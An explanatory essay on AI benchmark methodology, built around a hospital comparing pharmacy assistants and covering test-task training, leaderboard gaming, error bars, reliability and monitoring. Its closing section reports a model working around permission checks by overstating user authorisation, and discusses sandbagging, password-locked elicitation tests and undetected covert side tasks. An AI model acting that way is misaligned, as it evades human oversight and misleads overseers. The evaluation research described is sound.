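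If rankings carry over to new data, beating an earlier result is informative even when the scores themselves don't carry over. This would justify what Hardt calls the "iron rule" of machine learning. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes it, researchers justify a new method mainly by showing that it beats the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark.

The ImageNot experiment, however, trained every design on the same data. Developers of language models choose their own training data and rarely publish it, so a ranking of their models also reflects those choices. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but that researchers can fix them. One fault he has studied is that some models have had much more training for a test than others.

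### Training on the test task

A language model can score higher on a benchmark because its training prepared it for that kind of task. Similarly, a student who has worked through fifty old multiple-choice papers will probably beat an equally knowledgeable student who has never seen one, even if all the exam questions are new. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task", which they define as using knowledge of the tasks in an evaluation when training a model. For example, a developer might add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose data sources by comparing the benchmark scores they produce. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require exposure to the test items, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable.

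One study compared 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant, on MMLU and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. With the same amount of computing in pretraining, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same preparation. They trained each one further on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining gap between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

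This result alone doesn't prove that preparation caused the original gap, since extra training might bring all models closer together. Two further experiments make that alternative less likely. In one, the researchers trained only some of the older models on the extra data, which gave those models an advantage like that of the newer models. Training all the older models on the same data then removed the advantage.

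In the other, they changed the format of two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the prompt omits the lettered options, and the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the text. Newer models had no apparent advantage in that format, but the advantage appeared when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, in the style of MMLU. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so practice with the multiple-choice format is the better explanation.

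Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same, sufficient training on the task before comparing scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) developed this proposal in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Benchmarks meant to measure similar skills often rank models differently, but in this study the rankings agreed much better after every model received the same training.

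Having evaluators tune every model before the test might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats a benchmark as a game between developers. Under current practice, the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own strategy. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the game with tuning has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

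### Objections to equal preparation

The main practical difficulty is choosing the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the source, so an evaluator who picks the data could influence the result. Wang and Heckel also point out that MMLU tests knowledge, but the usual preparation for it consists largely of reading exercises.

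Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs no separate training set. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's questions many times and receives a reward whenever an answer matches its most common answer to that question. The choice of the first question changed the MATH500 score by less than a point.

One comparison covered Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and versions of it that other groups had trained further to improve reasoning. In published scores, those versions beat the original by 27 points on average. Once all the models had received the same preparation, the gap almost vanished. Models trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so some of the reported gains do seem to reflect better reasoning.

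Their comparison has weaknesses. The 27 points come from several groups' papers, so part of the gap may reflect different protocols. The method also trains a model on the test questions, though not on their answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same. This suggests that memorised questions did not inflate the scores much, but the training may also have taught the model some mathematics, in which case the score after training no longer measures what the model could do before.

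Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that preparation adds cost, that suitable data may not exist for many tasks, and that evaluators could struggle to correct for a developer's private data. Evaluators also can't freely retrain a model when its developer keeps the parameters secret.

Finally, a buyer may not want the correction. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing unmodified models is still useful for judging their performance on release, and present equal preparation as a way to see what a model could achieve after adaptation. The hospital doesn't plan to retrain either model. If A does better because its developer trained it on thousands of pharmacy questions, that is a good reason to keep A. But if its lead comes only from training on choosing between four lettered options, that lead may disappear when a pharmacist types a question in full.

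### The Leaderboard Illusion

On Arena, which has no fixed questions, a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, not counting ties, and a 17-point lead means about 52%.

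*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported an audit of the ranking that covered about 2 million votes and 243 models. Some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names and published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 in the months before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

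When a company tests many versions of a model and picks the one with the highest score, that score may be partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

Private tests also give companies data in the form of users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. Training on this data lets a model practice for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved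 little.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had entered its own models in Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

### The reply and the later rules

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, the company that ran the ranking, disputes much of this. It says that LMArena's policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, that any company could use them, and that Arena-Hard has only 500 items and uses a language model as judge. It estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would raise the best score by only about 11 points, and that this bonus would disappear as new votes came in.

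LMArena is partly right about the size of the effect, because the paper's much larger estimate comes from a simulation whose result depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had to assume. The paper also reports inconsistent results for the simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

LMArena also correctly points out that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can benefit from such chance variation. Each copy's 95% interval extended about 21 points either way. With intervals that wide, the best of 27 equally good versions would score a little over 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this excess, which is why LMArena's figure is smaller.

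The developer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public reply did not address selective disclosure. Even if new votes eventually correct the winning version's score, readers don't learn how many versions the company tried or how the others scored.

Arena had already changed its rules once that month. Meta's high-ranking entry had been a version of Llama 4 customised to please human voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Arena also added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking.

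The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address some of the criticisms:

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Companies receive private scores privately and may withdraw a version during testing |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no stated number |
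| Retire the same share of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | A public list of models retired from voting |

Arena also marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which removes most of the luck from the score. A company that wants its score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if the released model differs. But companies still receive conversation data from private tests, so those with more versions to test can get more practice material.

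Arena now publishes its corrections, which helps outsiders judge the scores. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of session, in which an ordinary chat turns into a comparison of two models. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when a model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the chat. It adjusted the scores for both effects.

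### Whether a benchmark measures what its name claims

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. For example, the 500 questions about medicines might be called "clinical reasoning" but mostly reward remembering doses. A's lead would then be evidence of better recall, but not necessarily of better clinical reasoning.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025) reviewed how carefully benchmark makers deal with this problem. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

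Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which means different things to different people. About 41% of all the papers therefore offered a widely accepted definition, and 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results, so readers of most of these papers couldn't tell whether a three-point lead was due to chance.

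Benchmark makers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers, they used only datasets that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of the mathematics competition AIME, which bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles more awkward numbers. The pharmacy benchmark would have a similar weakness if its questions came from licensing exams, which state the patient's weight and kidney function neatly. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete tasks from real work.

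Some of these counts depend on judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers published no evidence that it is. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences, and everything after 2024.

The hospital can apply the review's advice to a benchmark it didn't build. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing any skill that a task requires but isn't meant to measure. If the benchmark accepts answers only in a strict format, the hospital could check how many of B's 115 errors were correct doses in the wrong format. If 20 were, and A had made no such errors, B would lead on knowledge of medicines by 405 to 400.

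### What a comparison table must state

The hospital's table for the contract decision might look like this:

| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Which model answers more written questions about medicines correctly |
| Items | Benchmark version 2.1, all 500 questions, no exclusions |
| Models | Exact versions, suppliers, training cutoffs and dates of the runs |
| Prompt | The benchmark's standard prompt for both, with no tuning |
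| Tools and budget | No web search; up to 8,000 tokens per answer; cost of each run |
| Attempts | One per question |
| Grader | Name and version, with the result of the pharmacists' check |
| Scores, with standard errors | A 80.0% (1.8); B 77.0% (1.9) |
| Difference | A leads by 3.0 points; paired standard error 1.3; 95% interval 0.4 to 5.6; correlation 0.74 |
| Grouping | None known; with related questions, the number of groups and a corrected standard error |
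| Averaging | Over questions; B leads by 3.0 points if adults and children count equally |
| Selection | Every version and prompt tried for each model, with all scores |
| Preparation | Any known training on similar questions or exposure to these ones |
| Interests | Who ran the test, who paid for it and who had seen the questions |

A supplier's brochure usually gives the scores and little else. The hospital can ask for the missing entries and the item-by-item results. If a supplier can't provide them, the hospital should run both models itself, which would probably take an afternoon for 500 short questions.

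## What a score shows about reliability

Suppose the hospital keeps its current model, and the finished assistant answers 270 of the 300 final questions correctly. A manager will want to know how often pharmacists can expect a wrong dose. The 90% score doesn't show whether the assistant would always miss the same 30 questions or has a one-in-ten chance of missing any question. The hospital could handle the first case by warning pharmacists about certain leaflets, but that wouldn't help in the second.

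### These questions, or questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how often a system would answer the test's own questions correctly over many repeated runs. Generalized accuracy is how often it would be right across all the similar questions that could have been in the test.

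The best estimate of both may be 90%, but the chance errors differ. If the team reruns the same 300 questions, the score changes only because the assistant answers some of them differently. If the team writes 300 new questions, they may also happen to be harder or easier. For generalized accuracy, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the relation

standard error² = ( B + W / k ) / n,

where n is the number of questions, k is the number of times the assistant answers each one, B is the variance between questions in its chance of being right, and W is the average variance between its answers to a single question. For benchmark accuracy, B drops out. Three assistants with the same 90% average can therefore have quite different standard errors, shown here in percentage points:

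| Chance of a right answer | Benchmark accuracy, one run | Generalized accuracy, one run | Generalized accuracy, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 100% on half the questions, 80% on the rest | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 100% on 270 questions, 0% on 30 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The ordinary formula gives 1.7 points in every row, which is correct for generalized accuracy after one run but can be much too large for benchmark accuracy. Extra runs help only if the assistant's answers vary.

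The hospital needs generalized accuracy, because its pharmacists will ask new questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough for the regression suite, which always uses the same questions.

### Separating hard questions from unsteady answers

A single run can't show which row of the table describes the assistant. If the team runs each question several times, it can fit what statisticians call a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance p of a right answer follows

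log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − d,

where a is the system's ability and d is the question's difficulty. An assistant with a = 2.2 has a 90% chance on a question of average difficulty (d = 0) and a 50% chance on one with d = 2.2.

The method assumes that the difficulties follow a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates how wide it is. If the assistant gets one question right eight times out of eight and another only once, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the estimated curve is wider. If it gets nearly every question right seven or eight times, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the curve stays narrow.

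Keller and colleagues applied this to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's summary of the report, the mixed models gave about the same accuracy figures as plain averages but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so evaluators could tell which model was better on those questions but not which would be better on new ones.

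A group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Both tasks are from BIG-Bench Hard. The models answered each table problem more consistently, and the table problems differed more in difficulty. On the fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. A developer could look for what makes certain table problems hard, but a list of missed fallacies would be less useful because the next run would produce a different list.

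The estimated difficulties also help check a test. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. Different questions may be hard for models and for people, or the labels may be wrong.

The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. If a few leaflets are far harder than the rest, a single bell curve may describe their difficulty poorly. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and the pharmacy team should do so before it relies on the smaller error.

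### Four questions from each leaflet

All the standard errors in the table are calculated as if the 300 questions were independent. Suppose the correlation between results from the same leaflet, estimated from the tuning set, is 0.2. With four questions per leaflet, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 300 questions provide as much information as about 188 independent ones. The standard error after one run rises from 1.7 to 2.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 94%.

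Even two reading tests can have very different correlations. Miller's figures for Anthropic's models imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 for DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, but only 0.1 for RACE-H, which has about three.

Even a standard error corrected for grouping can mislead when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, tested several kinds of interval on simulated grouped questions. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies bell-curve intervals.) Only the intervals from a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. With 75 leaflets, the team could reasonably compute both that Bayesian interval and one from the corrected standard error, and report the wider one.

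Repeated answers to one question are also related, so eight runs of 300 questions don't amount to 2,400 independent trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes how this can obscure a result. Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts for its Claude 2 model, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

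### Right every time

If eight pharmacists ask a language model the same question in one week, the hospital wants all eight to get the right dose. The usual measure of this reliability is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at an item succeed, averaged over the items. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

Assistants with the same 90% average score can differ in how many questions they get right on all of eight independent attempts. An assistant that has a 90% chance of being right on each question does this on 0.9⁸, or 43%, of them. If it is always right on half the questions and has an 80% chance on each of the rest, the figure is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or 58%. If it always misses the same tenth of the questions and always gets the others right, the figure is 90%.

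The team needs at least eight runs per question to measure directly how often the assistant gets a question right all eight times. If it ran each question five times and raised each observed success rate to the eighth power, its estimate would be too high on average. An assistant with a 90% chance on every question has a 59% chance of getting a given question right all five times, and the calculation would treat such questions as certain successes. The average estimate would be 65%, while the correct figure is 43%.

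Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, offer a better way to estimate the chance of a long streak of successes from a few runs. They fit a flexible curve to the distribution of success rates across questions, allowing for luck in each small sample, and calculate pass^k from the curve. They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded runs per question. When they used ten of those runs to predict the chance of 60 successes in a row, the simple calculation was off by 12 points on average and the curve by 5.

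Tironi and colleagues recommend counting directly when there are at least k runs. The curve also can't make up for a shortage of questions. With 30 mathematics problems and five runs of each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The pharmacy team can run 300 short questions eight times at little expense. Those runs count as one use of the final test if the team plans them in advance and changes nothing between them.

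### The Princeton study of agents

Repeated runs matter more for agents, because one wrong step can spoil a long task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested agents on 165 research tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and file handling, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports 14 models, over 500 benchmark runs and twelve metrics, and the later conference version of the study has 15 models.

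The twelve metrics cover four areas:

- consistency: whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same across runs
- robustness: whether accuracy survives rewording, faults and format changes
- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are.

Accuracy rose considerably over 24 months of model releases, but the combined score for the first three areas improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They usually chose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded a request.

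Predictability improved unevenly. Newer models' average confidence came closer to their success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they had done correctly. The pharmacy assistant could have the same weakness. If it claimed 90% confidence in every answer and was right 90% of the time, its average confidence would match its accuracy, but pharmacists couldn't use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

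The measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 for a task that the agent always completes and 0 for one that it completes half the time. It is also 1 for a task that the agent always fails. The three assistants in the earlier table would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. But a weak model that fails the hard tasks every time also scores well on consistency, so the finding may partly reflect repeated failure. It is better to look at consistency and accuracy together, or at pass^k, which gives no credit for tasks a model fails every time.

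Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right would be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from that, and that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. Their evidence is strongest for the last point. How far reliability lags behind accuracy is less certain, because the estimate depends on two benchmarks, one set of agent software for each, and the choice of metrics to average. They also reduced the models' randomness where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those in the study.

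How reliable the assistant must be depends on how the hospital uses its answers. An assistant that is right 90% of the time may be useful to a pharmacist who checks each dose against the leaflet, but it would be unacceptable if it entered doses directly into patients' records.

### Errors too rare to appear in the test

Most of the 30 wrong answers might be harmless, such as a missing unit that any pharmacist would notice. Suppose none was dangerous, where "dangerous" means that following the answer could seriously harm a patient. If the true rate of dangerous errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean test is

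p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

For 300 questions the limit is about 1%, so at 95% confidence, a test that finds no dangerous errors can't rule out as many as 10,000 in a million uses. Because the questions are grouped by leaflet, they give only as much information as about 188 independent questions, which raises the limit to roughly 1.6%. Kaur warns that putting an adjusted sample size into this formula gives only an approximation.

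To support a dangerous-error rate below one in 10,000, the team would need 29,956 independent questions with no dangerous errors. If one error turned up, it would need about 47,400 questions in all. At four questions per leaflet, even the smaller number would require almost 7,500 leaflets, and the team would need more because of the correlation within leaflets.

Kaur argues that small tests are still informative about common failures. Suppose a model has no failures on a test of 520 items. That result is nearly 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

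Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced the number of runs needed by concentrating tests where failures were most likely. They took school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered around a few details. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures came from versions in which two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. Their method learns which details lead to failures, tests versions with those details more heavily, and gives each of those results less weight to compensate. At best, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. Models that were all more than 99.9% accurate differed in failure rate by a factor of up to 2.4.

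The pharmacy team could apply the same idea by hand. Suppose 5% of real questions concern liquid medicines, where errors in concentration are easy to make. The team tests 3,000 questions about liquids and 3,000 about everything else, and finds 30 dangerous errors, all with liquids. The estimated rate for all questions is 0.05 × 1%, or 5 in 10,000. But finding no errors in 3,000 questions about other medicines is still consistent with an error rate of about 0.1% for them, so the true total could be nearly three times as high.

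Kim and colleagues also had advantages that the team lacks. They could automatically generate problems with known answers, and they knew how often each version occurred because they had set the frequencies themselves. They tested three fairly small models and left out combinations where failures were too rare to estimate.

Every one of these limits holds only for questions like those in the test. If 5% of real questions contain a misspelled drug name and the test has none, 30,000 clean answers say nothing about misspellings. The assistant could give a dangerous dose for one misspelling in ten, and the rate in use would be at least 0.5%, or 50 times the limit the team thought it had established. (Deliberate misuse is harder still to bound this way, because an attacker looks for the rare input on purpose.)

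### When the users change

A model's results can change when real people use it, even if the subject matter stays the same. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

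When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than these participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answers.

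The researchers picked 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and the models' scores on them had little relation to how well people did with the models' help. Tests with simulated patients, played by a language model, predicted people's results only weakly.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all now old, and newer models may ask better questions. Pharmacists also know which details matter, so the hospital should expect a smaller gap. The hospital can measure the gap by asking twenty pharmacists to solve cases with the assistant and grading the dose each pharmacist writes down, instead of the dose the assistant states.

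### Forecasts from past conversations

A developer with an earlier system in use can test a new model on real questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often each would occur after release, then checked the forecasts against real use.

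Forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For failures whose rates changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. In the main test, on GPT-5.4, the method did no better than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates had barely changed.

The worst forecast was for a failure in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between their testing software and the live product. If the software had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

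The way people use models also changes over time. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that. A forecast from January's conversations may therefore be out of date by June. Even a very large replay can miss rare failures. One that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

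The hospital could test the model on its pharmacists' past questions, with patients' details removed. These questions would include the misspellings and missing patient weights that the 1,200 written questions lack, but a pharmacist would have to work out the right answer to each one.

### Monitoring after release

Once pharmacists use the assistant, the hospital can collect evidence it could not have had before. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops on the subject for NIST. They give three reasons to monitor: to confirm that a system works as expected in real conditions, to catch unforeseen outputs and gradual changes, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in a new setting. The hospital can detect changes in the assistant by rerunning a fixed set of questions, but this won't detect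 changes in what pharmacists ask.

Suppose pharmacists check a random 100 of each week's answers against the leaflets. After four weeks, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a fall from a long-run average of 90% to 85% would stand out. If they found no dangerous answers among the 5,200 checked in a year, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers would be about one in 1,700, compared with one in 100 from the final test. This assumes that neither the assistant nor its use changed during the year, and that the answers are independent. The limit would be less reliable if many questions were about the same few drugs.

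The sample should be random. If the hospital counts only the errors that pharmacists report, it will miss plausible wrong doses that nobody noticed. Reports are still worth collecting, because they can cover any answer, not just the 100 sampled each week, and a single report of a tenfold overdose is reason enough to investigate.

Rao and colleagues found that methods for this monitoring are still immature. Practitioners struggle to detect gradual change, and they have not settled how often to check or how much to leave to automatic graders. Monitoring also detects an error only after a pharmacist has received the answer. The hospital should therefore require pharmacists to confirm every dose against the leaflet at first, and relax the rule only for types of question where a large random sample has shown no dangerous errors.

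## What results show about dangerous abilities and behavior

Suppose the hospital is thinking of letting the assistant enter doses in patients' records, behind a lock that opens only when a pharmacist approves the entry. Its security staff need an ability test, which measures what a model can do, to find out whether the assistant could get past the lock if told to try. They also need a behaviour test, which measures what a model tends to do, to find out whether it would do so on its own, say late at night when a dose is urgent and nobody is free to approve it.

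A model may be able to do something harmful but rarely do it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, while monitoring internal use, it had found Claude Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic could measure how rarely this happened only by observing the model's behaviour, because an ability test could have shown only that the model was capable of it.

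| | Ability test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the assistant open the lock when told to try? | Does it open the lock when nobody has asked? |
| Evaluators' job | Help the assistant succeed | Watch what it does without steering it |
| Effect of tuning or training on the final items | Usually makes the model look more dangerous | Usually makes the model look safer |
| Effect of too little work by the evaluators | Makes the model look safer | Makes the model look safer |

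The third row shows that keeping test material separate prevents a different error in each kind of test. A leaked answer on BrowseComp makes a model look more capable than it is. If the solutions to a test of dangerous abilities leak, the likely result is therefore a false alarm, which wastes time and may delay a useful product. Leaked scenarios from a behaviour test may instead allow a dangerous model to pass.

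### Two ways to misjudge an ability

The security staff write 80 tasks, each with a different lock, and put 50 in a development set and 30 in a final test. At first the assistant opens 4 of the 50 development locks. It opens 15 when a tool shows it full error messages, and 21 when it can also try several approaches and keep the best. After two more weeks of work, it opens only 22. The staff then freeze the set-up and run the final test, where the assistant opens 12 of the 30 locks, or 40%.

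If the staff had stopped after the first attempt, the assistant might have opened two of the 30 final locks, and the hospital might have wrongly decided that its records were safe. Weak elicitation causes this error. If the staff had instead studied the final locks and written hints for each one, the assistant might have opened 27. Most of that score would come from the staff's knowledge of those locks, so it would exaggerate the danger to locks the assistant had not seen.

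How much the higher figure exaggerates depends on the attacker. Someone who can practise on the hospital's own lock for a month will also find hints that suit it, so for that person the higher figure may be closer to the truth. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to different kinds of attacker. Attackers vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power, so evaluators should say which attackers' efforts their own work is meant to match.

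### When a low score is evidence of safety

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluators failed to bring it out, or that the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The score alone can't distinguish these, but the development log can help evaluators judge whether they failed to bring the ability out. In the hospital's log, the results rose steeply and then levelled off despite two more weeks of work, which suggests that no easy gains were left. If the results had still been rising when the staff stopped, the final score would mainly reflect how much time the staff had.

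A useful record includes the hours and computing power used, the set-ups tried, the development score after each one, whether the evaluators could retrain the model or only prompt it, and how they handled refusals. Anthropic tests some dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version of its models, which has no safeguards, because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability.

Evaluators can also test their elicitation methods by training a model to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the methods don't recover the ability without the password, a low score from them on another model deserves less trust. Methods that do recover it may still fail on a model that hides an ability in some other way. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but the company also ranked it among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without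 detection. That skill makes the monitoring result weaker evidence that the model didn't sandbag.

A test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a limit quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR couldn't set a limit from them. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on trends in earlier models, mistakes it had seen in the model's work, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

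Five months later, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, relying mainly on one task, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was not paid for the work. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. These terms matter because, as tests become too easy, more of the evidence comes from the company whose model is being tested.

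### How a developer uses the scores

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for catastrophic risks, and the company tests each new model against them. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example of how the company uses the results. They are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards and is on general release, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users.

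For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had reached it. The higher threshold, CB-2, is for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Fable 5.1 could not do this, and released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

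Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Specific weaknesses are better evidence than a low average score, because outsiders can ask whether each one would stop someone and whether a better set-up would remove it.

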